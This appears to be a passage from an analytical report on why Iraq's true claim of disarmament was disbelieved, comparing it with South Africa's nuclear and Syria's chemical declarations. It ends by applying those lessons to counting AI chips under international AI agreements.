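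### The cheater's dilemma

Braut-Hegghammer (2020), in *Cheater's Dilemma*, argues that Iraq was trapped by its own earlier false declarations, and rejects the idea that it was bluffing. Admitting more about its old programmes proved that it had lied, which made other governments less willing to lift sanctions, but continuing to deny everything also kept the sanctions in place.

The clearest example is a debate in the spring of 1995, when UNSCOM had strong evidence of a biological weapons programme. Pauly quotes a recording of a meeting that May in which Tariq Aziz argued for admitting to the programme. Aziz said France and Russia were inclined to ease the sanctions but could not defend Iraq while its account had such a large gap. Hussein Kamal wanted to keep quiet about putting biological agent into weapons. According to Braut-Hegghammer, this was because Iraq had hidden its biological weapons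 inside its chemical declarations, so admitting to them would reopen accounts that inspectors had nearly closed.

As a compromise, the government admitted in July that it had made biological agent in bulk but denied loading any into weapons. Braut-Hegghammer calls this denial ridiculous, since nobody makes large quantities of anthrax for warfare and then leaves it in tanks. Iraq lied so that it could give up one secret without recalculating how many bombs and warheads it had made.

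The nuclear programme followed a similar pattern. Jafar Dhia Jafar, who had prepared Iraq's nuclear disclosures, later wrote, "One cover-up led to another, and another". *Harrer on Iraqi WMD* (2020), a blog post with extracts from Gudrun Harrer's history of the nuclear inspections, gives the example of a filament-winding machine that inspectors seemed to have forgotten. Declaring it late would only have made them ask what else was missing. Harrer concludes that Iraq's piecemeal admissions in the early years destroyed the credibility of its real attempt to come clean between 1996 and 1998.

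In at least one case Iraq withheld evidence that could have helped to clear it. After the invasion the CIA learned that Iraq had concealed records of how it had used and destroyed its missing Scud propellant. The records would also have revealed that before 1991 Iraq had made its own oxidiser, one of the propellant's ingredients, which it had not admitted. Protecting this minor secret left inspectors suspecting that Iraq still had missiles.

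Iraqi officials were still making similar choices in 2002. Braut-Hegghammer found that early that year the government considered publishing its old weapons declarations in newspapers to answer American and British accusations. Officials objected that this would expose former suppliers, reveal military details of Iraq's missiles or break treaties against spreading weapons knowledge. None of them objected that it would reveal a current programme. When Iraq wrote its declaration that autumn, it removed some historical information it had given before, fearing that someone would read it as evidence of a new violation. Inspectors could easily have seen those omissions as further concealment.

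The leadership also had trouble getting its own people to cooperate. Rihab Taha's silence about the anthrax she had dumped near a palace was an extreme case, but Braut-Hegghammer found many others. Ministers spent hours pleading with their staff to believe that the order to cooperate was genuine. Some scientists hid valuable documents, including centrifuge designs, in their gardens, either to sell them or because they expected the government to fall. Others proposed new weapons projects in the years before the war, which officials rejected because they would violate UN resolutions. Saddam and his ministers repeatedly asked whether Iraq had any active programmes. Braut-Hegghammer thinks they were worried about what their scientists were doing, though an outsider might have taken the questions as a sign of interest.

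Her account explains much of Iraq's behaviour after its first lies, but not why Iraq told them. In April 1991 Iraq had no earlier declarations to contradict, and its weapons scientists recommended full disclosure, but Kamal overruled them. Some of the officials whose papers she used also had reason to present themselves as trapped rather than dishonest. What they wrote at the time is harder to dismiss, because they could not know how it would look later.

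### Punishment whether or not Iraq complied

Iraq's leaders would have had less reason to fear an embarrassing admission if they had been sure it would end the sanctions. Pauly (2025) argues in *The Art of Coercion* that a threat works only if its target believes that giving in will protect it from punishment. This creates what he calls the assurance dilemma. A government can make its threat more credible by showing that it is determined to punish, but this also makes the target doubt that the government will hold back after getting what it wants.

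Pauly identifies several reasons why a state may expect punishment even if it complies:

- Its opponents may attach several demands to one punishment, so that meeting some of them brings no relief.
- Different governments may be able to punish it independently, and satisfying one will not stop another.
- Its own admissions may give its opponents new grounds for punishing it.

Resolution 687 made the end of the oil embargo depend on chemical, biological, missile and nuclear disarmament together. France and Russia wanted to reward partial progress, but the United States and Britain insisted that Iraq complete its disarmament first. Iraq's disclosures also supplied evidence against it.

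On a recording from August 1991, Saddam is already complaining that he has given the Americans all his weapons and received "not even a piece of bread" in return. Only weeks earlier, Iraq had destroyed most of the weapons it was hiding and told nobody, so he was expecting a reward for a concession that Washington did not know about.

His later complaints had more substance. In November 1993 Iraq accepted the long-term monitoring it had resisted for two years. It hoped that the Security Council would then lift the sanctions at once, but the Council did not. In October 1994 Saddam moved troops towards Kuwait, hoping to trade their withdrawal for sanctions relief, but the United States kept the other governments united and he backed down. Early in 1995 Aziz predicted that even after Iraq had removed the technical and legal excuses for sanctions, the United States would keep the sanctions for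 political reasons.

Former UN and American officials later confirmed that lifting sanctions would have been difficult. Rolf Ekéus, UNSCOM's first chairman, said that his strategy depended on governments lifting sanctions once Iraq had disarmed, but that doing so would have been too damaging politically for American leaders. Lee Feinstein, a former State Department official, recalled that Congress would have attacked the Clinton administration for drastically loosening sanctions. In March 1997 the US secretary of state, Madeleine Albright, said publicly that the United States did not agree that sanctions should end if Iraq met its weapons obligations. The following year Congress passed the Iraq Liberation Act, which made replacing Saddam American policy.

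Saddam told his advisers that they could have "sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors". At a meeting in 1998 he said that in three years Iraq had carried out 95 per cent of what the UN required, and that the last 5 per cent might take another ten years without any result. Iraq stopped cooperating that August. The CIA later judged that it did so partly because it believed the UN would never clear it.

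Pauly also explains the timing of Iraq's admissions. Iraq usually confirmed what inspectors could already prove, because that gave them no new evidence. When Kamal defected in August 1995, Saddam had to assume that inspectors would soon know everything Kamal knew, and Iraq released far more than it had before. The timing fits Pauly's argument well, but it also fits the cheater's dilemma. A state that still had weapons might do the same, so the pattern is better evidence of how Iraq decided what to admit than of whether it was hiding anything.

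Pauly's argument is weakest for the beginning and end of the inspections. Iraq submitted its false declaration in April 1991, before it had any experience of complying without reward. In November 2002 Saddam readmitted inspectors although he had less reason than ever to expect anything in return, and Pauly acknowledges that his theory fails in this case. American firmness was also partly a response to Iraq's conduct. *The Gulf War's Afterlife* (2021) describes how Washington insisted on keeping sanctions while Saddam's government was committing atrocities against its own people and failing to give inspectors full access.

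Pauly and Braut-Hegghammer also disagree about when Iraq lost hope of sanctions relief. Pauly thinks Iraqi leaders had concluded by the end of 1995 that compliance would not end sanctions. Braut-Hegghammer was surprised by how long they kept trying, and thinks only Albright's statement in 1997 stopped them. If she is right, a credible offer of relief in 1996 might still have changed what Iraq disclosed.

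### Inspections and Saddam's personal security

Saddam also had reasons unrelated to banned weapons for keeping inspectors out of some buildings. The political scientist Gregory Koblentz, whose argument Helfont summarises, focuses on the Special Security Organization, which spied on other spies and on ruling party members to prevent coups. In 1991 Saddam gave this trusted agency the job of hiding weapons from the UN. After Kamal's defection, UNSCOM wanted to know how the concealment had worked, which required investigating the people who protected Saddam.

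Saddam's fear was reasonable. The CIA had supported a coup attempt against him in the mid-1990s, and American intelligence agencies worked with UNSCOM and had penetrated it. In January 1999 American officials acknowledged to newspapers that the United States had used UNSCOM to collect intelligence on Iraq. Even an inspector who was only looking for missiles could therefore have gathered information useful for a coup, such as where Saddam's guards were based and how they communicated.

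But the inspectors had good reason to want access. The agency had hidden weapons and documents before, so it might have locked one of its offices either to protect Saddam or to hide weapons. UNSCOM could not find out which without going inside, and Saddam feared letting inspectors in.

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman see this as an obstacle to arms control in general. A state that lets its rival inspect it can often prove that it isn't building weapons. But access that is good enough to reveal cheating may also give the rival the information it needs for a successful attack. The two sides can agree only if some level of access satisfies the inspecting state without endangering the inspected state.

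If inspectors needed to see 70 per cent of Iraq's sensitive sites before they would trust it, and Saddam could safely show them 80 per cent, any level of access in between would satisfy both. But if Iraq's lies made the inspectors demand 90 per cent, and American plots meant that Saddam could safely show only 50 per cent, no agreement would be possible, even if Iraq had no weapons. In the 1990s both sides made the problem worse, Iraq by lying and the United States by using inspections to spy on a government it was trying to overthrow.

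This helps explain the confrontations at palaces and security offices after 1996, but not why Iraq gave false figures for anthrax or VX, which inspectors could have corrected without entering a palace. It also explains less about the last inspections, because by then Saddam apparently feared an invasion more than spies. Braut-Hegghammer found orders from late 2002 to let inspectors into sites even without Iraqi escorts. Inspectors had much better access by then, but they could not use it to determine what Iraq had poured into the ground in 1991.

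### How the CIA explained its own mistake

In 2004 the CIA began a series of retrospective studies to find out why it had misunderstood Iraq. It completed one of them, "Misreading Intentions", in January 2006, and the government declassified it, with many deletions, in 2012. *A Classified CIA Mea Culpa on Iraq* (2012), an introduction published with the study, notes that its most striking admissions come near the end. One is that analysts did not spend enough time on the possibility that Iraq had changed its behaviour and that what it was saying by the end of 1995 was "for the most part, accurate".

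The review identified 1995 as the turning point, judging that Iraq adopted a policy of disclosure and better cooperation after Kamal's defection. Passages quoted by Time describe "clumsy but genuine Iraqi moves toward transparency" that analysts failed to recognise and instead took as confirmation that Iraq could hide banned programmes. In one such move, the government handed over the chicken farm documents, which it had planted there so that it could disclose them and blame Kamal for hiding them.

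According to the review, analysts had concentrated on the hunt for weapons, which mattered most to the United States, and thought less about what a paranoid dictatorship would want to protect, such as its reputation and security. "Deceptions were perpetrated and detected, but the reasons for those deceptions were misread," it concluded. The CIA had decided on an explanation very early. In an October 1991 paper cited by Braut-Hegghammer, it judged that Iraq was defying the UN mainly to preserve its future options, not because it feared having its past exposed. This was a sensible reading a few months after inspectors had photographed trucks carrying away nuclear equipment, but the agency never seriously reconsidered it.

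The way US intelligence agencies organised their work may have made it harder to notice a change. *Issues for the US Intelligence Community* (Kerr, Wolfe and colleagues, 2005), a review by former senior intelligence officers, found that the agencies had kept technical analysis of Iraq's weapons apart from analysis of its politics and culture. A specialist in anthrax production might know why Iraq's figures did not add up without knowing that the scientists responsible were afraid of Saddam's guards.

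Iraqi records have since supported the view that some of the most suspicious evidence Colin Powell presented to the Security Council came from Iraqi efforts to avoid suspicion. Braut-Hegghammer found an order telling Iraqi staff not to mention nerve gas in any communication. Iraq had none, and officials were trying to remove anything that an inspector might cite as a violation. Helfont reports that other officials ordered a site cleaned because they worried that inspectors would detect residue from a programme that had ended long before.

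The CIA wrote its review with the benefit of hindsight. In 1996, an analyst who suggested that Iraq was now being honest would have had to explain why it was still making false statements about where it had destroyed its anthrax and whether it had ever loaded VX into weapons. "For the most part, accurate" was true of Iraq's claim to have no arsenal, but too generous a description of its declarations. The analysts' real failure was assuming that Iraq's lies could have only one purpose.

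Better analysis might not have changed American policy. Paul Pillar, the senior US intelligence officer for the Near East from 2000 to 2005, argued in a *Foreign Affairs* article quoted by the Carnegie Endowment (2006) that the flawed intelligence "was not what led to the war". In support, he cited the agencies' judgments that Iraq was probably several years from having a nuclear weapon and was unlikely to use its other weapons against the United States unless Saddam's rule was in mortal danger.

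### When honest and cheating states behave alike

An example shows how several of these explanations could work together. Suppose that ending the sanctions is worth 10 points to Iraq, but full disclosure loses it 3 points because it has to admit old lies and expose its security services. An honest Iraq, which has destroyed its weapons, loses only those 3 points. A cheating Iraq would also lose hidden weapons that it values at 9 points. If Iraq discloses little, it keeps its secrets and the sanctions continue, which counts as 0.

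| | Discloses fully, gets relief | Discloses fully, gets no relief | Discloses little |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest Iraq | 10 − 3 = 7 | −3 | 0 |
| Cheating Iraq | 10 − 3 − 9 = −2 | −3 − 9 = −12 | 0 |

If sanctions relief always follows full disclosure, an honest Iraq will disclose because its payoff is 7 rather than 0, while a cheating Iraq will not because it would end up at −2. Inspectors can then learn a great deal from whether Iraq discloses. But if relief never follows, both an honest and a cheating Iraq do best by disclosing little, and inspectors who treat that as a sign of guilt will be wrong whenever Iraq is honest. The accounting gaps in the earlier probability example have the same weakness as evidence.

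In practice Iraq would have had to guess its chances. An honest Iraq gains from disclosure only if

10 × (chance of relief) > 3

so it needs a chance of more than 30 per cent. To get relief, it has to convince the inspectors, and then the Security Council has to lift the sanctions. If Iraq thinks that each of these has a 50 per cent chance, and that the Council will not act unless the inspectors are convinced, its chance of relief is 0.5 × 0.5 = 25 per cent, and it keeps quiet. If either step were certain, the chance would be 50 per cent and it would disclose.

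The cheater's dilemma and the missing records reduce Iraq's chance of convincing the inspectors. The assurance dilemma reduces the chance that the Council will act even if they are convinced. Saddam's fear for his safety means he stands to lose more from disclosure. If he would lose 6 instead of 3, an honest Iraq needs a chance of success above 60 per cent. If Saddam did value Iran's uncertainty, silence would be worth more than 0 to him.

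The numbers are invented, and the example treats Iraq as one person making one decision. Iraq actually disclosed things in pieces over 12 years, and some of its officials disobeyed orders. But the example shows why increasing the pressure could fail. Harsher sanctions make relief more valuable, which should encourage an honest Iraq to disclose, but they discourage disclosure if they also convince Iraq that relief will never come.

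### Which explanations fit together

Most of these explanations are compatible, and each best fits a different period. In 1991 Iraq lied because it expected the inspections to be short and weak, and it destroyed the weapons because it feared an attack. Between 1992 and 1995 it was mostly protecting its earlier lies. By 1996 it had given up most of its important secrets, but inspectors were moving closer to Saddam's security services, and Washington was making it increasingly clear that sanctions would stay in place whatever Iraq disclosed. Western analysts misread Iraq throughout, but the error became serious only after 1995, when they kept their old explanation even though Iraq's behaviour had changed.

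The explanation that Saddam deliberately kept the inspectors unsure is the hardest to reconcile with the others, which assume that by the mid-1990s he wanted them to believe he had disarmed. He could have wanted different things at different times, or enjoyed the effect on Iran without planning it. But as the main explanation, deliberate doubt conflicts with what he told his own ministers. It also makes the American error seem more excusable than it was, because the CIA would have had less reason to examine its own assumptions if Saddam had fooled it on purpose.

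Pauly's account also conflicts somewhat with Braut-Hegghammer's. Pauly treats most of Iraq's behaviour as a calculated response to pressure. But if scientists were burying documents in their gardens against orders, some of that behaviour was not Saddam's choice, and a better American offer would not have changed it. Pauly accepts that Iraq was badly managed but thinks that Braut-Hegghammer's account, taken alone, puts too much blame on mismanagement. A credible offer would probably have improved what the government chose to disclose, but would not have changed everything that its frightened or opportunistic employees did.

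By 2003 it may no longer have mattered whether Iraq could make its claim believable. Braut-Hegghammer reports that Amir al-Sa'adi made several proposals that spring for resolving the remaining questions, and that Blix thought they could have worked within months, at least in substance. But Pauly concludes that nothing Saddam did could have prevented the invasion. In July 2002 Condoleezza Rice, Bush's national security adviser, told the diplomat Richard Haass to save his breath because the president had already made up his mind on Iraq. The final American ultimatum required Saddam to leave the country, and Bush said privately that the troops would go in even if he did.

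Historians who disagree about the reasons for the war will also disagree about how much a believable disclosure would have mattered. *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?* (2023) divides them into a security school, which thinks the Bush administration mainly wanted to remove a threat from weapons and terrorism, and a hegemony school, which thinks it mainly wanted to preserve and extend American dominance. A believable disclosure could have weakened the security case for war, but it would have done little to change a wish for dominance.

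The journalist Steve Coll, in his 2024 history *The Achilles Trap*, shares Pauly's low opinion of the final diplomacy. Pauly quotes him calling it "a test designed for Saddam to fail". Coll adds a fuller account of how badly Saddam misread the Americans. Saddam thought the CIA was so capable that it must already know he had no weapons, so he took the accusations as a pretext and saw little point in working harder to disprove them. The Vindicator's *The CIA misread Saddam*, a 2004 news report on the ISG's findings, had already described how he overestimated the agency's spying. It also quoted a former CIA officer who said that senior Iraqis "really thought they could cut a deal" shortly before the invasion.

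Many of the scientists who had dealt with the inspectors also thought the accusations were a pretext. When American intelligence officers questioned them after the war, a former inspector came into the room to clear up old gaps in the material balance. This surprised the scientists, who had assumed that nobody in Washington cared about the answers.

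## South Africa and Syria: one declaration believed, one rightly doubted

South Africa and Syria also gave inspectors accounts with gaps. South Africa built nuclear bombs, dismantled them in secret and convinced the IAEA that they were gone. Syria gave up a large chemical arsenal after 2013 but hid part of its programme, and the OPCW, which oversees the treaty banning chemical weapons, never accepted its declaration as complete. Later discoveries showed that the OPCW was right. Comparing these cases with Iraq's helps to show what, apart from the gaps, made Iraq's true claim so hard to believe.

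### How the IAEA counted South Africa's uranium

By the end of the 1980s South Africa had six nuclear bombs and part of a seventh. It dismantled them before joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991, when it promised not to have nuclear weapons. Kelley (2023), who worked as an IAEA inspector in South Africa and Iraq, points out in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* that South Africa's secrecy broke no agreement. On joining the treaty it had to declare its nuclear material, but not where the material came from or what it had been for. Iraq, by contrast, had violated Resolution 687 by destroying its weapons without supervision.

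According to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, a reference website, inspectors found about 400 kilograms of highly enriched uranium at Pelindaba, a nuclear site near Pretoria. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that South Africa's bombs relied on, but most of this stock contained 90 to 95 per cent. That was suspicious, and outsiders soon guessed that the uranium came from weapons, but the government said nothing about the bombs until March 1993. Waldo Stumpf, who headed the state's Atomic Energy Corporation, said the government had feared confrontational inspections like those in Iraq.

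The IAEA's member states asked the agency to verify that South Africa's declaration was complete. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, notes that people had long claimed South Africa might have a weapons programme. Inspectors can weigh and sample the uranium on a list, but to find out whether the list is complete, they have to work out how much uranium the country ever made.

The IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992) describes how inspectors checked South Africa's declaration. South Africa first offered the operating records of the closed Pilot Enrichment Plant, which had made its highly enriched uranium. When the inspectors said these were not enough, it added the plant's accounts and electricity data, the records of a second enrichment plant, figures for imports and transfers, and its own past estimates of missing material. The rules required it to keep records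 for only five years, but many went back to the mid-1970s.

The inspectors then calculated a material balance for uranium-235. An enrichment plant does not create this isotope. It splits uranium into a small enriched stream and a large depleted one, so the uranium-235 that goes in should equal the amount that comes out. Suppose a plant takes in 100 tonnes of natural uranium containing 700 kilograms of uranium-235. Its enriched product contains 350 kilograms, and the operator records the other 99.6 tonnes as depleted uranium with 0.30 per cent uranium-235:

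700 − 350 − (99,600 × 0.0030) ≈ 51 kg

This gap would be alarming if it were real, because the IAEA treats 25 kilograms as roughly enough for a bomb. But if the depleted uranium contained 0.35 per cent uranium-235, almost nothing is missing, and a measurement error of 0.05 percentage points would have created the whole gap.

The IAEA reported an "apparent discrepancy" in South Africa's balance but gave no figure for it. The plant had measured its valuable enriched uranium properly, but it had no formal programme for checking its measurements of depleted uranium, which managers considered nearly worthless. The IAEA thought this might explain the discrepancy. It found another discrepancy at the second plant and suggested a similar cause.

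The inspectors also tested this explanation against the plant's electricity use, the times when each part of it was running, and its registers of uranium received and produced. These records agreed with one another and with the declared production over 15 years. The highly enriched uranium in the declaration also matched what the plant had recorded sending out. To hide a large production run, South Africa would have had to falsify several kinds of records consistently. However, the electricity data began in 1980, so they did not cover the highly enriched uranium the plant made from January 1978 to August 1979.

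In September 1992 the IAEA reported finding no evidence that South Africa's inventory was incomplete, though South Africa had still not told the agency about the bombs.

### How South Africa's claim survived its destroyed records

President F. W. de Klerk revealed South Africa's nuclear weapons programme to Parliament on 24 March 1993, according to South African History Online. By then the country had destroyed most of the weapons records and much of the arsenal. The IAEA therefore faced a claim much like Iraq's, from a government that said it had secretly eliminated its weapons but had kept little proof.

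Kelley, the agency's only vetted weapons engineer, investigated the weapons claim in about 30 person-days of fieldwork, while his colleagues spent hundreds of person-days on the uranium figures. The uranium mattered more than the lost paperwork because South Africa had kept it when it dismantled the bombs. The bombs could not work without it, so if inspectors could account for nearly all of it, little was left for a hidden bomb. Inspectors could not do the same in Iraq, which had poured its anthrax and VX into the ground, because the discarded material could not be weighed.

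South Africa gave the IAEA a standing invitation to visit any place connected with the weapons programme, and granted every request to see other industrial and scientific organisations. The two sides agreed in advance that inspectors would not investigate foreign suppliers or the military systems meant to deliver the bombs. South Africa had bought some of its supplies in breach of sanctions, and naming the sellers could have led to prosecutions. UNMOVIC later counted missing supplier names against Iraq. Kelley considers South Africa's restrictions reasonable and writes that they did not stop the IAEA from resolving the case.

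During the visits, inspectors also found highly enriched uranium at a site used for test explosions, where they had not expected any. They traced it to a workshop that had handled both natural and enriched uranium and contaminated one with the other. In Iraq, by contrast, unexpected traces of VX on warhead fragments started a dispute that inspectors never settled.

The IAEA confirmed in August 1994 that South Africa had dismantled all its bombs. It finished checking the original declaration in 1995, but took until 2010 to conclude formally that all of the country's nuclear material was in peaceful use or otherwise adequately accounted for. Specialists were still working out the contents of some uranium waste in 2012. Kelley describes this as an accounting problem that raised no fear of a revived weapons programme.

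Kelley writes that South Africa's statements about its weapons proved true "as far as could be determined". He is partly judging his own investigation, and outsiders would struggle to check his conclusion. He reports that in the late 1990s the IAEA lost its files on the daily work in South Africa, and that when some turned up in 2008, someone shredded them.

### Syria's declaration and the attacks that followed

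In August 2013 a sarin attack killed an estimated 1,400 people in Ghouta, near Damascus, according to the Arms Control Association's *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*. The next month, under pressure from Russia and the United States, Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention to avoid American and allied airstrikes, according to Arab News' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). President Bashar al-Assad's government declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons material.

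Much of this disarmament was real. Foreign contractors and governments destroyed all the declared chemicals that left Syria in 2014, and the OPCW verified the destruction of all 27 declared production facilities. But it kept finding gaps and contradictions in the declaration. According to the May 2026 issue of its monthly report, *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme*, inspectors had raised 26 issues since 2014 and resolved seven. The other 19 involved large quantities of "potentially undeclared and/or unverified" agents and munitions. Like UNSCOM's lists, the OPCW's list covered what inspectors could not confirm.

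The attacks that followed were much stronger evidence. According to the OPCW's March report, its investigators found in January 2026 that there were reasonable grounds to believe a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped a chlorine cylinder near a hospital in Kafr Zeita on 1 October 2016. The gas injured 35 identified people and affected dozens more. The attack showed that Syria was breaking the treaty, but it was weak evidence of hidden stocks because chlorine is a common industrial chemical. Sarin has no comparable civilian use, and it killed people in the town of Khan Sheikhoun in 2017, when Syria was supposed to have given up its entire chemical arsenal.

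In July 2020 the OPCW's Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare where it had made and stored the weapons used in three attacks in March 2017, to declare any weapons it still had, including sarin, and to resolve the open issues. Syria did none of this, and the following April the OPCW's member states suspended several of Syria's rights under the treaty, including the right to vote.

### What inspectors found after Assad fell

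Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, and the new government let OPCW teams begin visiting suspected sites in March 2025. Assad's government had declared 26 locations, but the OPCW had information that more than 100 others might have been involved in the chemical weapons programme. At one site, inspectors took samples from decaying barrels buried in the soil. Laboratories found one chemical warfare agent in the samples from August 2025 and a second in those from January 2026.

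In May 2026 a team found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets, along with chemicals, equipment and thousands of pages of documents. Some of the rockets were the type used at Ghouta, according to the United Nations' *'Momentous Discovery' Marks 'Major Leap Forward' in Accountability for Syria's Chemical Weapons*. In June Syria expanded its declaration to include another production facility, a chemical used to make nerve agents, empty munitions and two storage sites. The UN's disarmament chief told the Security Council that in August inspectors verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, the first chemical munitions destroyed in Syria under OPCW verification since 2014 (United Nations, *The situation in the Middle East*, 2026).

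Ibrahim (2026), in *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime*, reported for Syria's state news agency that inspectors had identified more suspected chemical weapons equipment in early November. Assad's government had also failed to report nuclear material to the IAEA, according to UN News' *Security Council LIVE* (2026).

These discoveries prove that Syria's declaration was false, but so far they do not include a large arsenal ready for use. The 42 bombs were empty. But inspectors still have many suspected sites to visit, and nobody knows how much Assad's forces used, moved or destroyed before he fell.

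Russia, Assad's former ally, told the Security Council in June that the OPCW was assigning blame without an adequate investigation. The new government has an interest in exposing the old one, but the OPCW had doubted the declaration for a decade before that government took power, and OPCW inspectors collected the samples from the barrels themselves.

Even a cooperative government can lose track of evidence. Syria reported finding 75 undeclared cylinders at a site near Aleppo, but the cylinders then disappeared. The army opened an investigation, and the OPCW said it was ready to receive the findings. Inspectors would probably have been less patient with a similar loss in Iraq in 1998.

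In July 2026 the Executive Council restored Syria's rights, citing a "significant change in circumstances" (Euronews, *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights*, 2026). As of May, Syria had completed none of the measures the Council demanded in 2020. Its fellow members, including the United States and Russia, decided to trust the new government before it could give a full account.

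### Three states compared

| | Iraq, 1991 to 2003 | South Africa, from 1991 | Syria under Assad, from 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surviving records | Good for imported missiles, poor for agent and its destruction | Good for uranium production; most weapons records destroyed | Many records existed, but inspectors received them only after Assad fell |
| Access | Often obstructed, much better from late 2002 | Every requested site, with two agreed limits | Declared facilities; wider access only after Assad fell |
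| Record of lying | Repeated false declarations | Hid the bombs until 1993, but inspectors found its uranium declaration consistent | False declaration, followed by chemical attacks |
| Change of government or policy | Same ruler, and a change of policy that outsiders doubted | Policy changed before the inspections | No change until December 2024 |
| What others stood to gain from belief | Relief from sanctions for Iraq's trading partners, but a loss of leverage for Washington and London | A new treaty member without nuclear weapons | In 2013, a way to avoid airstrikes |

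South Africa may have benefited from other governments' wish to believe its declaration. Kelley writes that the IAEA's summary reports supported South Africa's aim of showing that the programme had ended responsibly. But political interest cannot explain the whole difference between the two cases. The OPCW refused to call Syria's declaration complete, even though Washington and Moscow both had a stake in the 2013 agreement with Syria and could have presented it as a success if the declaration had been accepted.

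Telling the truth also had different consequences for the three governments. Iraq faced the cheater's dilemma, because each admission exposed an earlier lie, and its disclosures in 1995 made inspectors more suspicious. De Klerk's disclosure was embarrassing, but it explained the uranium South Africa had already declared and did not contradict the figures. Syria's present rulers can reveal everything they find because the false declaration was Assad's, and their disclosures in 2026 helped restore Syria's rights.

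### The evidence that separated them

A gap in a country's account does not by itself show that the country still has an illegal programme. An analyst who saw only the lists of unresolved issues for Iraq and Syria would have had good reason to question both declarations, but no way to tell which country still had such a programme. South Africa's account also had a gap, concerning material for nuclear bombs.

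The sarin attacks were different because a state without chemical weapons could not have carried them out. Take the earlier example of an analyst who starts with a 20 per cent chance that a state has hidden weapons. Suppose that a state with hidden sarin would use it 30 per cent of the time, and that investigators would wrongly blame an honest state for such an attack 1 per cent of the time. After an attack, the estimate becomes:

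(0.20 × 0.30) ÷ (0.20 × 0.30 + 0.80 × 0.01) = 0.060 ÷ 0.068 ≈ 88%

In the earlier example, the accounting gap raised the same estimate only from 20 to 21 per cent when honest states usually had gaps too.

Evidence like South Africa's plant records could also lower an estimate considerably. Suppose an analyst starts with a 60 per cent chance that the state has hidden enriched uranium. If a cheating state could make its electricity, production and transfer records agree 20 per cent of the time, and an honest state's records would agree 90 per cent of the time, the estimate falls to 25 per cent:

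(0.60 × 0.20) ÷ (0.60 × 0.20 + 0.40 × 0.90) = 0.12 ÷ 0.48 = 25%

These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why both kinds of evidence were more useful than the gaps. Iraq offered inspectors little of either kind. Its past lies did not prove that it still had weapons, and it lacked production records good enough to show that little could be missing. Nobody caught Iraq using chemical weapons after 1991, but this was only weak evidence that it had none, because it could have kept some in storage for years without revealing them. Syria, by contrast, was fighting a civil war and had many occasions to use hidden weapons.

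### What three cases cannot settle

Honesty and good access helped South Africa convince inspectors, but so did the kind of weapon it had built. Highly enriched uranium is difficult to make, and inspectors can measure it decades later. Chemical and biological agents come from more ordinary ingredients, and a crew can pour them away in an afternoon. In Iraq, the IAEA built a much fuller picture of the nuclear programme than UNSCOM could of the anthrax, even though the same government had lied about both.

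The comparison also cannot show how much each of the five factors in the table mattered. Even if each factor could only be favourable or unfavourable, there would be 32 possible combinations, and three countries can cover at most three of them. South Africa did well on nearly every factor, so its case cannot separate their effects. Syria before and after Assad comes closest to a controlled test, because the government changed while the country and many of the gaps in its declaration stayed the same. But access, available documents and other governments' attitudes also changed.

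The cases are also unusual because outsiders eventually learned a great deal about what each government had done. A state that hid weapons, satisfied the inspectors and never lost power would still be on record as having complied.

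## 2023 to 2026: how a compliant state could fail an AI chip count

Proposals to limit AI by international agreement would extend to computer chips the kind of accounting that inspectors attempted in Iraq, South Africa and Syria. Each government would record how many AI chips its country has, where they are and what happened to the rest. Chips fail, are scrapped or are stolen. If their owners kept poor records of these losses, a compliant state would have a gap it could not explain, and other governments might suspect a secret AI project.

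### Why an agreement might count chips

AI companies build their most capable models in training runs, which can use thousands of specialised chips for months. Governments that wanted to limit these runs could try to track the people, data, algorithms, electricity or chips involved. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) compares these resources. Algorithms and training data take up very little space, so they are easy to hide. Power plants are hard to hide, but their electricity has many other uses. High-end AI chips have few other uses and fill large buildings, so inspectors could track them without prying into much else.

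Governments would also have to monitor how owners use their chips, because a count does not show this. That monitoring depends on the count, since even perfect monitoring of every declared data centre would not detect a model trained on undeclared chips.

The count would also have to become stricter over time. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), the number of operations, or individual arithmetic steps, needed to train a model to a given level of ability has fallen about threefold each year. If that continued for three years, 1,000 chips could do what had once taken 27,000. The paper's draft agreement would therefore restrict AI research as well as chips.

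### What the main proposals require

Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) contains an early and detailed description of how chip accounts might work. Baker adapted methods from nuclear inspections to show that such a system was possible, but did not recommend it. States would tell an international organisation the location, technical specifications and unique identifier of each cutting-edge AI chip, and would also declare the machines that make the chips. Chips suitable for data centres would be allowed only in factories, data centres, storage sites or "elimination facilities", where workers destroy them, or in transit between these places.

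Inspectors would monitor factories' output and purchases to make sure nobody was producing undeclared chips. At data centres, they would choose identifiers at random and ask to see the matching chips. They would also use satellite images and tips from intelligence agencies to find suspicious sites to inspect. When owners wanted to get rid of chips, inspectors would watch the destruction, or owners would have to store the chips until they were obsolete.

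Random checks can be very efficient. Suppose a state lists a million chips, but 25,000 of them are not where it says they are. A formula that Baker adapted from earlier work gives the number of chips that inspectors must ask to see for a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one missing:

ln(1 − 0.90) ÷ ln(1 − 25,000 ÷ 1,000,000) ≈ 91

Inspectors could therefore catch this false statement by checking 91 chips. The method would not help a state that openly said 25,000 chips were gone but could not prove it.

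Baker also discusses Iraq, but as an example of a cheating state that passed inspections. Before 1991 Iraq came close to building nuclear weapons despite inspections of its declared sites, and governments responded by making nuclear inspections much stronger. Stronger inspections make cheating harder to hide, but they do not necessarily help an honest state prove that it has complied.

The 2025 study by Baker and colleagues would have organisations declare the large groups of chips they own and how they use them. A register of individual chips is not strictly necessary in this scheme, but would make checking easier. The study describes six layers of verification, each meant to work even if the others fail:

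- security features built into the chips
- devices that read the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure such things as power use
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

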